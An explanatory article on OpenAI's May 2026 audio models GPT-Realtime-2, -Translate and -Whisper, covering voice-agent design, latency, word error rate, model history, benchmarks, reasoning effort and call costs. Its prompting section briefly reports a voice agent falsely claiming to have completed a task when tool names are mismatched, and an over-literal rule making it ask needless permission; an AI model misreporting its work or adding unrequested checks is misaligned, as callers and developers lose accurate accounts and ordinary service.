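# GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Realtime-Translate and GPT-Realtime-Whisper: OpenAI's May 2026 audio models

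## The May 2026 release and how live voice software works

GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Realtime-Translate and GPT-Realtime-Whisper are audio models that OpenAI released to developers on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's line of speech models goes back to 2022. GPT-Realtime-2 powers voice agents, programs that talk with a person and carry out tasks for them. GPT-Realtime-Translate translates speech in more than 70 languages into speech in any of 13 while the speaker is still talking. GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribes speech as it arrives. Developers use the Realtime API, which streams audio to and from a model over an open connection, to build all three into their own apps and phone lines. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) also points developers to the Playground, a web page where they can try a model before writing any software. Rooprai (2026), in *OpenAI unveils three audio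 models for real-time voice tasks*, reported for Reuters that the property site Zillow, the travel agency Priceline and the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom were already testing the models.

Voice software has to cope with how fast people answer each other. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, cite earlier research which found that, across ten languages, the most common gap between one speaker's turn and the next is between 0 and 200 milliseconds. That is too short to think of a reply and start saying it, so listeners must be preparing their answer while the other person is still talking. Most voice software starts working on a reply only after the speaker's sentence ends. How long the caller then waits depends a good deal on how the developer built the system.

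### One question through a cascade

Suppose a customer calls a clothes shop and asks, "Did you send the *blue* jacket?", stressing "blue" because the last parcel contained a green one.

The older design for answering such a call is the cascade, a chain of separate models. Detection software first waits for a stretch of silence to conclude that the customer has finished speaking. A speech recogniser then turns the recording into text, a language model writes an answer, for which it may look up the order, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. In the simplest version, according to *ChipChat* (2025), each part waits for the previous one to finish. The customer therefore waits for all the steps in turn, plus the time the audio takes to cross the network.

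The recogniser's transcript reads "Did you send the blue jacket?" whichever word the customer stressed, and the language model receives only that transcript. A customer who stresses "send" wants to know whether the parcel has left, but one who stresses "blue" wants to know whether the shop picked the right colour this time, and "Yes, it went out on Tuesday" doesn't tell them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, list this loss of prosody (the rhythm, pitch and stress of speech) as a drawback of a cascade, along with the way errors spread. If the recogniser mistakes "blue" for "new", the language model has no recording to check the transcript against.

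Developers still build cascades because a person can read the text passed between the stages, which makes it easier to trace a wrong answer to the part that caused it. They can also replace the recogniser without changing the rest. OpenAI also supports this design, which it calls a chained voice pipeline. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends it for calls where software should check or approve an answer before anyone hears it.

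A cascade can also be quick, because its stages can stream, passing on partial output before they finish. For example, the synthesiser starts on the first sentence while the language model is writing the second. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) attributes real-time speed to this overlap rather than to any single fast model.

### The same question through a speech-to-speech model

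GPT-Realtime-2 is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcription step. Software still has to detect that the customer has stopped talking, but a single model then takes the sound of the question, works out a reply and starts producing speech. This removes the delays caused by handovers between recogniser, language model and synthesiser, and the model receives the stress on "blue" together with the word. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* gives lower latency (delay) and the extra information in the caller's tone as the design's two benefits.

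Some of the delay remains because the audio still has to cross the network, the model needs time to compute, and any look-up in the shop's records takes time. The system also still has to wait for the end of the question. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that speech-to-speech models still relied on a separate turn detector, and that the large model could not begin until the detector had detected the end of the turn.

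*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) argues that speech models can receive the tone of a question but leave such information largely unused, and that a cascade is sometimes faster than a speech-to-speech model. A speech-to-speech model also lacks the readable text that a cascade produces between stages, so developers have less to inspect when something goes wrong.

### Sessions and connections

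Each call to the shop takes place inside a session, which is one open connection to the Realtime API. OpenAI's *Realtime and audio* describes three types of session, one for each model. A voice-agent session keeps a record of the conversation, replies to the caller and can use tools. A translation session continuously turns incoming speech into translated speech, without waiting for the speaker to finish a turn. A transcription session returns only text, which the server sends while audio is still arriving, in newly available pieces called transcript deltas.

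At the start of a voice-agent session, the developer chooses a voice and writes the instructions, for example that the agent works for a clothes shop and should confirm an address before changing it. The developer can change most settings later in the call, but not the voice once the model has spoken. A session lasts at most 60 minutes.

Developers have a choice of three connection methods, depending on where the sound comes from:

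- **WebRTC** is an open standard for sending live audio, video and data with little delay, and it suits browsers and mobile apps, where the network may be unreliable.
- **WebSocket** is a two-way channel that OpenAI recommends for server-to-server use, when the developer's own server already has the audio.
- **SIP** is a protocol for phone calls over the internet, and with it, as OpenAI's *Realtime API with SIP* describes, a developer can direct calls from an ordinary phone number to the API.

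With any of them, sound can travel in small pieces as the person speaks. In *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*, Zhang and McDonald (2026) call this the most important property of WebRTC for AI, because software can start transcribing or reasoning before the speaker has finished.

### Audio tokens and the context window

Language models work on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Sound has no such ready-made pieces, so it has to be divided into tokens first. In the most common method, described in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an encoder divides the waveform into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more whole numbers. The model learns to predict the next number as it would the next piece of text, and a decoder turns the predicted numbers back into sound. Mimi, the encoder and decoder in a speech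 model called Moshi, uses 12.5 frames a second and eight numbers per frame, so ten seconds of speech become 1,000 tokens.

OpenAI's count for the Realtime API is much coarser, with one audio token per 100 milliseconds of the user's speech and one per 50 milliseconds of the model's. Ten seconds from the customer make 100 tokens, and ten seconds from the agent make 200. These tokens are a unit for billing, and the model's internal representation may well be finer. OpenAI charges for GPT-Realtime-2 by the token, and for GPT-Realtime-Translate and GPT-Realtime-Whisper by the minute.

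Tokens also determine how much of a call the model can use. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, and OpenAI raised it from 32,000 to 128,000 for GPT-Realtime-2. Each time the agent replies, the server sends the model the whole conversation so far, so later replies involve more input than early ones. If the conversation outgrows the window, the server drops the oldest messages first by default. The model could then lose an order number given in the first minute of the call, and the agent would have to ask for it again.

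In a full 60-minute session where customer and agent each talk for half the time, the customer's speech comes to 18,000 audio tokens and the agent's to 36,000, for a total of 54,000. That would have overrun the old context window well before the end of the session. It fills less than half of the new one, although instructions, text and look-up results also take up room.

### Tool calls

To find out about the jacket, the agent needs the shop's order records, and a model has no way to open a database by itself. It makes a tool call, a request that outside software do something. Function calling is OpenAI's name for the mechanism here, and it works like this:

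1. The developer gives the model a list of functions with a description of each. One might be "find order", which needs an order number.
2. When the customer's question requires it, the model produces a short structured message containing the name of the function and the order number.
3. The developer's software picks up the message, searches the records and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The software asks the model for a new response, and the model speaks the answer.

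So the model can only request a search or a refund. The developer's code determines whether it happens, which makes that code the natural place for a permission check. This adds a delay, since the model has to run twice with a database search in between. A developer can cover some of the silence with a preamble, a short spoken phrase such as "let me check that" before the main answer.

### Deciding whose turn it is

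Voice activity detection software detects from the audio when someone starts or stops speaking. It is on by default in voice-agent sessions, and OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes two modes.

The default mode uses silence to detect the end of a turn. The developer sets how loud a sound must be to count as speech and how long a silence must last to end the turn. OpenAI's sample configuration waits 500 milliseconds before the model starts on a reply, which is already more than double the usual gap between human speakers. A shorter setting makes the agent quicker but more likely to interrupt, because people pause mid-turn, for instance while reading out an order number. Lu and colleagues report that older phone systems treated about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn, which was tolerable for simple commands but bad for everything else.

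The alternative is a semantic mode, which also uses the speaker's words. A classifier estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished, so the system waits longer after a sentence that trails off in "ummm..." than after a firm statement. Developers can also turn off detection and have the user hold down a button to talk.

The same software handles interruptions. If the customer says "no, the other order" while the agent is talking, the API detects the speech, cancels the reply and starts a new one. The model may already have produced speech that the customer has not yet heard. The system has to remove this unplayed part from the record of the conversation; otherwise the model would continue as though the customer had heard the whole reply. The server does this over WebRTC and SIP. Over a WebSocket, the developer's software has to stop playback and report how many milliseconds the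 customer heard.

GPT-Realtime-2 is turn-based, meaning that it waits for the speaker to finish before it answers. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people can on the telephone. The difference is clearest with what linguists call backchannels, such as the "uh-huh" or "ok" a listener says to show attention without wanting to take over. A turn-based agent that stops at any sound will break off mid-sentence when the customer says "ok". A full-duplex model can in principle keep talking, or say "uh-huh" itself while the customer explains the problem.

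The distinction between turn-based and full-duplex models is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) defines turn-based models as unable to listen while they generate speech, but says that running voice activity detection alongside them can produce a kind of full-duplex behaviour. Lu and colleagues complain that more than a dozen systems have been called full duplex for quite different abilities. GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced later in 2026, is full duplex in the stricter sense because the voice model itself handles the timing, without a separate turn detector.

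### Measuring delay and errors

Time to first audio is the delay between the end of a user's speech and the first sound of the reply. The measured value depends on when timing starts and stops. Popoca Moran and colleagues point out that two popular toolkits for building voice agents start timing when they *detect* the end of speech, which is later than the actual end, and stop when they release the reply, before it reaches the listener. The toolkits' figures therefore leave out part of the caller's wait.

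Preambles make time to first audio even harder to interpret. An agent that says "let me check that" after half a second scores well on this measure, even if it gives the answer four seconds later. A later edition of OpenAI's *Voice agents* advises developers to time preambles separately from the answer the caller needs.

The same guide recommends comparing the median delay with the 95th percentile, or p95 latency, the delay that 95% of responses stay within. If 90 of 100 replies start after 0.8 seconds and the other ten after 3 seconds, the median is 0.8 seconds and the average about 1.0, which both look fine, but the p95 latency is 3 seconds. A user would hit the long pause about once in ten exchanges, and may well start talking again to fill it.

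For transcripts the standard measure is word error rate: the number of wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words actually spoken. In symbols,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S counts substitutions (wrong words), D deletions (missing words), I insertions (added words) and N the words spoken. Say the customer at the clothes shop speaks these ten words:

> Please send the blue jacket to fifteen Mill Road today

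and the recogniser produces:

> Please send me the blue jacket to fifty Mill Road

"Me" is an insertion, "fifty" in place of "fifteen" is a substitution, and the missing "today" is a deletion. Three errors over ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

The three errors count equally in the word error rate, even though the extra "me" makes no difference to the shop and "fifty" sends the jacket to the wrong house. Popoca Moran and colleagues call the word error rate a weak indicator of how well a system understands what someone said. An agent that takes addresses, prices or order numbers by phone depends on getting those few words right, but the measure gives them the same weight as any others.

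## OpenAI's speech models from 2022 to February 2026

OpenAI released Whisper, the first model in this line, in 2022 to transcribe recorded speech. It did this well, but its design made it awkward to use for live captions, and in a voice agent it could only be the first stage of a cascade.

### Whisper and its 30-second window

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) introduced Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. An earlier project that pooled seven existing datasets had only 5,140 hours. Web transcripts are often inaccurate, so the researchers filtered out many of the worst. The variety of voices and recording conditions in the audio made the model robust. On 25 recordings that included broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, Whisper's word error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point higher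 than that of human transcribers. OpenAI published the model and its code, so anyone could run or modify it.

Whisper always works on 30 seconds of sound at a time:

1. Software turns the 30 seconds into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds.
2. An encoder, the first of two neural networks, takes in the whole chart at once and produces a numerical description of the sound.
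3. A decoder, the second network, writes the transcript one token at a time, drawing on that description and on the text it has written so far. It also predicts which language it is hearing and when each phrase starts and ends.

For longer recordings, the software uses the predicted times to decide where the next window should begin, so a wrong time in one window can cause errors in the next. Radford and colleagues also found that the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, dropped the first or last words of a segment, or produced text unrelated to the audio.

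None of this is a great problem for a finished recording, but a live caption can't wait 30 seconds. Macháček, Dabre and Bojar (2023) pointed out in *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* that cutting the incoming sound into 30-second pieces gives a long delay and can split a word in two. The alternative is to fill the unused part of the window with silence and run the model again whenever more speech arrives. Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *WhisperKit* that, with an update every second, one minute of speech takes at least 60 runs of the encoder, or up to 30 minutes of processed audio. Two windows would cover the same minute in a finished recording.

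The encoder has to reprocess the whole window when new audio arrives, because its representation of each moment depends on everything else in the window, including what comes later. New audio can therefore change words already on the screen, an effect *WhisperPipe* (2026) calls hypothesis drift.

Macháček and his co-authors dealt with drift by showing a word only once two successive runs had produced it. Suppose the customer at the clothes shop is giving an address, and the first run produces "Please send it to fifty" while the next produces "Please send it to fifteen Mill". The software shows "Please send it to" and holds back "fifteen Mill" until another run produces it too. On speeches from the European Parliament, the average delay was 3.3 seconds in English and 4.8 seconds for interpreters speaking Czech. Faster hardware could remove only part of that delay, because even if the model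 ran instantly, waiting for two runs to match would delay the text by about twice the interval between updates.

Durmus and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind WhisperKit, later cut the delay to 0.46 seconds. They retrained the encoder to treat each window as two separate 15-second blocks, which lets the software reuse a stored result for a block of silence, and they displayed provisional words that might still change. Whisper therefore needs substantial alterations to produce live text, whereas GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which shares its name, was designed for streaming.

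### GPT-4o and the Realtime API beta

ChatGPT's first Voice Mode was a cascade. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for a reply when the language model was GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds when it was GPT-4. Like other cascades, the system lost the speaker's tone. It also could not laugh or sing.

GPT-4o replaced the chain with one model, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. It became available in the API on 13 May 2024, according to OpenAI's developer *Changelog*. Developers who wanted to build a voice agent still had to chain models together until 1 October 2024, when OpenAI released the Realtime API in public beta.

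OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) describes a service that already worked much like the current one. An app opened a WebSocket connection, streamed the user's speech to gpt-4o-realtime-preview, a version of GPT-4o, and received speech back in one of six preset voices. The API handled interruptions and supported function calling. It was expensive, at $100 per million audio tokens for the user's speech and $200 per million for the model's, or about 6 cents and 24 cents a minute. A ten-minute call with equal talking time would have cost at least $1.50, plus the charge for resending the earlier conversation to the model with every turn. At launch, even the largest customers could run only about 100 sessions at once, a limit that OpenAI dropped in February 2025.

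On 17 December 2024 OpenAI added WebRTC, so browser and phone apps no longer had to rely on a WebSocket.

OpenAI extended the newer technology to transcription on 20 March 2025, when it released gpt-4o-transcribe and a smaller version, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe. Durmus and colleagues describe the larger one as GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with additional training for transcription. OpenAI continued to offer Whisper alongside them. In January 2026, after updating the smaller model, OpenAI recommended it over the larger one.

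### General availability in August 2025

OpenAI took the Realtime API out of beta on 28 August 2025 and released a new model called gpt-realtime. *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) lists several additions. Developers could connect ordinary phone lines through SIP, send the model images during a call, and attach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. OpenAI also added two voices, Cedar and Marin, and the model could keep talking while it waited for a slow tool call to finish.

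OpenAI set the price at $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million audio output tokens, which it called a 20% cut. This implies that the preview model's prices had fallen to $40 and $80 by then, well below what it cost at the start of the beta. GPT-Realtime-2 later launched at the same prices of $32 and $64.

OpenAI's changelog dates the Realtime API's general availability to 28 August 2025, and Obert's *OpenAI Realtime API*, a retrospective for the German technology site heise, also places it in that month. Some press coverage wrongly attributes this change and other features from August 2025 to the May 2026 release, probably by confusing the two announcements. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI launches three new real-time audio API models* has the API leaving beta in May 2026 and lists MCP, image input and phone calling as new. MarkTechPost's *OpenAI Releases Three Realtime Audio Models*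 (2026) makes the same mistake about the beta and presents Cedar and Marin as new voices.

OpenAI removed the beta interface on 12 May 2026, five days after the new models came out. Until then, it had kept the beta running alongside the finished interface. Developers who still used the beta had to change their software.

After gpt-realtime, OpenAI released the cheaper gpt-realtime-mini on 6 October 2025 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 on 23 February 2026. The changelog entry for GPT-Realtime-1.5 is a single line that lists no improvements, but OpenAI later used the model's benchmark scores as the baseline for GPT-Realtime-2.

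### GPT-Realtime-1.5 and hesitant callers

On OpenAI's own test of tool use, gpt-realtime scored 66.5%, up from 49.7% for the December 2024 preview model. OpenAI made the test by converting written prompts into speech, so the "callers" probably hesitated much less than real ones do. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) used human speakers instead.

Twelve speakers made 100 recordings. Some were native English speakers, and others had Korean or Russian backgrounds. Nearly all used the microphone built into an everyday device. The speakers received scenarios and phrased the requests in their own words, with "um", pauses, repetitions and false starts. In 21 scenarios, the speaker changed their mind partway through, as in "to New York, actually, make that Boston". The tasks covered travel, finance, housing and online shopping, and the harder ones required several tool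 calls in a row.

The tools were simulated and returned results instantly, so the measured delays don't include database time. To pass a task, a system had to call exactly the right tools with the right details every time. GPT-4o judged whether the details were correct, allowing for harmless differences such as date format.

Lin and colleagues tested five speech-to-speech systems and one cascade, which they built from Whisper, GPT-4o and OpenAI's speech synthesiser. They label OpenAI's entry "GPT-Realtime", but a footnote identifies it as version 1.5. In the table below, interruptions are replies that began before the user had finished speaking, and delays are averages in seconds, measured from the end of the user's speech.

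| System | Tasks passed | Replied at all | Interruptions | First tool call | First word | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 60% | 96% | 13.5% | 3.89 | 6.36 | 6.89 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 (Google) | 54% | 78% | 19.2% | 2.21 | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 (Google) | 49% | 92% | 14.1% | 4.61 | 7.03 | 7.26 |
| Cascade | 45% | 100% | 33.0% | 3.15 | 8.78 | 10.12 |
| Grok (xAI) | 43% | 94% | 25.5% | 0.63 | 5.97 | 6.65 |
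| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 96% | 47.9% | 6.01 | 3.88 | 8.40 |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed the most tasks and interrupted least. It led Gemini Live 3.1 by six recordings out of 100, too few to be confident about which of the two ranks first. The kind of task mattered more than the choice between these two systems. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 96% of the finance tasks but only 31% of the housing tasks, and its success rate fell from 75% on easy requests to 43% on hard ones.

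The systems differed more clearly on tasks in which the user changed their mind. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 59% of these tasks and the cascade 18%. In one recording, a traveller changes the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Only GPT-Realtime-1.5 got both the search and the spoken answer right. Gemini Live 3.1 had started searching for Rome more than two seconds before the traveller finished speaking. The cascade also searched for Rome, because Whisper had finalised the first part of the transcript before the correction arrived. Starting early makes an agent faster on simple requests, but it can also make the agent act on details that the caller then changes.

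The delays are long for every system. Callers to GPT-Realtime-1.5 waited an average of 6.4 seconds to hear anything. About 2.5 of those seconds fell between the first tool call and the first word, even though the tools answered instantly. Only 17% of its replies included a preamble. Ultravox used one in 88% of its replies and so spoke much sooner, but it often talked over the user, and its actual answer came later than GPT-Realtime-1.5's.

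### What the older models lacked

Long silences were one of three limits that OpenAI set out to address in May 2026. Developers could already reduce them through prompting. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026), written for gpt-realtime, recommends instructing the model to say one short line, or preamble, before any tool call and then make the call immediately. Without that instruction, the model might call the tool silently, as it does in one of the guide's examples when told to be proactive and not ask for confirmation. It could also fail silently, leaving the caller to guess whether the agent was still working. OpenAI advertised that GPT-Realtime-2 could speak preambles and tell the caller when something went wrong, with phrases such as "I'm having trouble with that right now".

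The 32,000-token context window was another limit, because a long call could exceed it. It was also small by the standards of OpenAI's text models. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, could take in up to a million tokens.

Developers also had no setting for how much a voice model should reason before it spoke. OpenAI had offered one for its text model o1 since December 2024, so developers could request a quick reply to a simple question and more reasoning on a hard one. With GPT-Realtime-1.5, they could not choose less reasoning for a question about a shop's opening hours than for a dispute over three overlapping refunds.

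## GPT-Realtime-2: reasoning during a live conversation

GPT-Realtime-2 added a setting for reasoning effort, with five levels. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. This helps with hard questions, but the text takes time to produce, and the caller hears only silence in the meantime.

People on the phone read meaning into silence. The review article *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* gives the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, gets no reply for two seconds, and says "Probably not", taking the silence as a no. In recorded conversations, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers. A caller may also think the line has gone dead. Agora, which sells tools for live audio and video, describes users hanging up during a tool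 call for that reason, but gives no figures.

One way to avoid the delay from reasoning is to turn it off. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a safety study of how medical voice agents handle interruptions, did this for all four language models it tested. The researchers treat about one second as the practical limit for a language model to start answering in a voice system, and reasoning can take several seconds or longer. OpenAI kept reasoning available in GPT-Realtime-2 but set it low by default, and trained the model to speak during part of the wait.

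### Five levels of reasoning effort

The developer chooses the level. In its prompting guide for the model, OpenAI suggests these uses:

| Level | When to use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | The task is simple and speed matters most | Timers, smart-home commands |
| low (default) | The caller needs a quick reply with some reasoning | Order look-ups, simple policy questions |
| medium | The task has several steps | Technical support, diagnosing a fault |
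| high | Deeper reasoning clearly improves the success rate | Deciding whether to involve a human, requests with several constraints |
| xhigh | The result justifies extra delay and cost | Complex planning, urgent triage |

OpenAI recommends starting at low reasoning effort for most voice agents and using the lowest level that can handle the job. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the first sound of a reply took 1.12 seconds at minimal effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, both well over 700 milliseconds.

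A single reasoning level rarely suits a whole call, so an app could presumably raise the effort partway through, when a simple enquiry turns into a dispute. Developers can also instruct the model when to reason. OpenAI's sample prompt has it answer simple look-ups at once, reason before multi-step tasks, and skip extended reasoning when it can't make out what the caller said.

### Preambles, parallel tool calls and spoken recovery

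GPT-Realtime-2 produces preambles by default before longer reasoning or a tool call. OpenAI advises developers to keep them to one short sentence about what the agent is doing, such as "I'll check that order now". It discourages "Let me think...", which gives the caller no information, and any preamble before an answer the agent could give immediately. Preambles don't reveal the model's reasoning, which stays hidden.

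The API labels each part of a reply as either commentary, which includes preambles, or the final answer. An app can use the labels to treat the parts differently, such as by showing a preamble on screen and speaking only the answer. Developers can also use them to measure how long callers wait for the final answer. Agora says a preamble lets callers correct a misunderstanding before hearing a long answer.

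A preamble only fills the time it takes to say, though. "I'll check that order now" lasts perhaps a second and a half. If the model needs five seconds to reason, the caller still hears more than three seconds of silence, even if the model reasons while the preamble plays.

To fill the remaining silence, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, paired a reasoning model with a much smaller language model that speaks in the meantime. In their paper, *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, the small model acknowledges the question at once. When the main model reaches a preliminary conclusion, the small one can turn it into another short update. If the speech runs out before the reasoning ends, the system requests a further update. When the reasoning is finished, it cancels any updates it has not yet synthesised. In the researchers'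 tests, this greatly reduced the silence, with accuracy close to that of a version that reasoned first and then spoke. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-Realtime-2 does anything similar internally.

Parallel tool calls shorten the wait. The model can request several look-ups at once and announce them with phrases such as "checking your calendar". If one database takes one second and another takes two, both results are ready after two seconds instead of three. According to OpenAI's API reference, only reasoning voice models such as GPT-Realtime-2 support parallel tool calls.

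OpenAI advises in its guide that when a tool fails, the agent should briefly explain what failed, not just apologize, and offer to retry once if the fault may be temporary. If the tool found no match for an order number, the agent should read the number back, because it may have misheard a digit. It should not keep retrying with the same details.

### Moving a hotel booking, step by step

In its launch announcement, OpenAI says Priceline would like travellers to be able to change a hotel reservation by voice after a flight delay. The call below is invented but uses documented features of the model and follows OpenAI's prompting advice. The agent can check a flight, find a booking, search for rooms and change a booking. It already has the flight number from the traveller's account.

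1. The traveller says, "My flight now leaves tomorrow, so can you move my hotel?" After 500 milliseconds of silence, the API treats the turn as finished and the model starts on a response.
2. The agent asks for the booking code. The traveller spells it out, and the agent reads it back one character at a time. The traveller confirms it.
3. The agent says, "I'll check your flight and your booking." The model requests both look-ups at once.
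4. The developer's software adds the results to the conversation and asks the model for another response. The flight lands tomorrow at noon, and the hotel booking runs from tonight until Saturday. The model begins to reason about which nights to change and whether the hotel will charge a fee.
5. Before the agent can answer, the traveller adds, "Actually, I need to stay until Sunday now." The API detects speech and cancels the response. The model discards its unfinished reasoning and starts a new turn.
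6. The model requests a search for rooms from tomorrow until Sunday, but the search fails. The agent says that it is having trouble with the room search and offers to try again. The traveller agrees, and this time the search works.
7. The agent says, "I can move your stay to tomorrow until Sunday for 60 dollars more. Should I go ahead?"
8. The traveller says yes, and the model requests the change. The agent tells the traveller that the new booking is in place only after the hotel's system has accepted it.

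Microsoft, which also offers the model on its Azure cloud service, says in its documentation that the reasoning in step 5 is discarded. The results of the two look-ups are already in the conversation, so the model can use them in the new turn without asking for them again. But it has to redo its reasoning, which could take several more seconds at a high effort level.

By default, any speech the API detects cancels the response, so an "okay, thanks" after the preamble could have the same effect as the traveller's change of plan. Developers can turn off automatic interruption, but the agent will then finish every response, even a long wrong answer that the caller is trying to stop.

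Cancelling a response also can't undo work that other software has already done. If the model had requested a booking change in step 4, the hotel might have accepted it before the traveller mentioned Sunday. OpenAI therefore recommends that an agent look things up freely, but describe any change, purchase or cancellation and wait for a clear yes before making it.

### The specification and "GPT-5-class reasoning"

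OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-2*, the model's specification page, lists the following:

- **Input:** text, audio and images, but not video
- **Output:** text and audio
- **Context window:** 128,000 tokens
- **Maximum output:** 32,000 tokens
- **Knowledge cutoff:** 30 September 2024

Image input lets an app user send a photograph of a damaged parcel while describing the problem. The output limit is far more than a spoken reply needs, since 32,000 audio tokens would be almost 27 minutes of speech. The model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff, 19 months before its release, so anything more recent, such as a new baggage rule, has to come from the developer's instructions or a tool.

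Microsoft's page for the preview version on Azure gives a context window of 256,000 tokens and lists only four effort levels, without xhigh. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI explains why their specifications differ. Latent Space's *GPT-Realtime-2, -Translate, and -Whisper* (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode did not get the new model at launch.

OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* describes a single process that covers audio input, reasoning and audio output, but outsiders cannot tell how these parts work together without knowing the architecture.

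OpenAI calls GPT-Realtime-2 its "first voice model with GPT‑5‑class reasoning". GPT-5 is a general-purpose model OpenAI released in 2025. The phrase suggests that GPT-Realtime-2 is a generation ahead of GPT-Realtime-1.5, which Latent Space describes as still having the intelligence of GPT-4o. But OpenAI did not define "class" or promise that GPT-Realtime-2 would match GPT-5 on any test, and the announcement compares its scores only with those of GPT-Realtime-1.5.

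OpenAI also didn't specify an effort level, although this makes a large difference. On Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the model scored 96.6% at high effort and 71.8% at minimal. At the default setting, low, callers may not get the level of reasoning that produced the higher score.

### OpenAI's advice on writing prompts

OpenAI recommends starting with a short prompt, testing it, and adding instructions only where the agent fails. GPT-Realtime-2 follows instructions more literally than earlier voice models, so a carelessly worded rule can do more harm. If the prompt includes "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything", the agent may ask permission to check an order's status. OpenAI suggests limiting the rule to actions that change a user's data.

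Literal reading can also cause trouble when callers and the developer use different words. In Microsoft's example, a prompt distinguishes an "order ID" from a "confirmation code". Callers may use either term for the same number, so the developer may need to broaden the wording.

The prompt should also use the tools' exact names. If it mentions "lookup_order" but the developer has named the tool "search_orders", the model may try to call a tool that doesn't exist or falsely report that it has completed the task.

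When collecting names and codes, the agent should ask for one item at a time and read it back before using it. It should read numbers digit by digit, because a mistake is easier to notice in "8, 3, 5, 2, 1" than in "eighty-three thousand five hundred and twenty-one". If the caller corrects one digit, the agent should repeat the whole number. Callers should spell out email addresses, since one missed dot can send a message to a stranger. If a spoken number is ambiguous, such as "one nineteen", which might be 119 or 1-19, the agent should ask which the caller meant. These steps make calls longer, but they help prevent errors in important details, which word error rate counts the same as errors in any other words.

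**Unclear audio.** If a caller says "Check order three one" and the sound cuts out, the agent should ask for the number again instead of looking up order 31. OpenAI advises against a preamble, tool call or extended reasoning here, because the model would be guessing at the missing words.

Voice agents tend to answer whatever they hear, including hold music and a television in the next room. OpenAI's solution is to give the model a tool called "wait_for_user" that does nothing except end the turn without a spoken reply, so the model doesn't have to respond to background noise with "I didn't catch that". If the caller goes quiet, a separate timer can prompt the agent to speak after a delay that the developer sets to between 5 and 30 seconds.

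OpenAI estimates that GPT-Realtime-2's context window holds roughly one to two hours of dense conversation, so many calls will end before it is full. A more likely problem is that the model uses the wrong one of two conflicting details, such as an old address instead of a new one. OpenAI advises developers who load records or earlier conversations into a session to label what is current, what is background, and what to ignore if two sources conflict.

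### What a ten-minute call costs

At OpenAI's billing rates, the caller's speech makes 10 audio tokens a second and the agent's makes 20. In a ten-minute call where each side speaks for five minutes, the caller's speech comes to 3,000 tokens and the agent's to 6,000. At $32 per million input tokens and $64 per million output tokens, the basic cost is:

3,000 × $32 / 1,000,000 + 6,000 × $64 / 1,000,000 = $0.096 + $0.384 = $0.48

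The total audio bill is higher than this because the server resends the entire conversation to the model for every response, and OpenAI charges for it as input each time.

Suppose the call consists of 20 exchanges, in each of which the caller speaks for 15 seconds and the agent replies for 15 seconds. Each exchange adds 150 + 300 = 450 tokens to the conversation. The second response requires the model to take in 450 tokens of earlier conversation, the third 900, and the twentieth 8,550. Over the whole call this comes to:

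450 × (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 19) = 85,500 tokens

That is more than nine times the amount of speech in the call. At the full input price, repetition alone would cost $2.74.

Caching avoids most of this. The server can reuse its earlier processing of input that has not changed, and OpenAI then charges $0.40 per million tokens, one eightieth of the full price. The agent's latest reply may not be in the cache when the next turn begins. A developer explained in the OpenAI forum thread *Why does each new request in Realtime API get more expensive?* that, with the earlier gpt-realtime model, it costs the full input price the first time it returns as part of the conversation. If GPT-Realtime-2 works the same way, the bill looks like this:

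| Audio | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's new speech | 3,000 | $0.096 | $0.096 |
| Agent's speech | 6,000 | $0.384 | $0.384 |
| Agent's replies, sent back for the first time | 5,700 | $0.182 | $0.182 |
| Other repeated conversation | 79,800 | $2.554 | $0.032 |
| **Total** | | **$3.216** | **$0.694** |

With caching, the call costs about 7 cents a minute. Fora Soft's *OpenAI Realtime API pricing*, a guide from a software company that builds voice agents, estimates 6 to 11 cents a minute for GPT-Realtime-2.1, a later version with the same audio prices.

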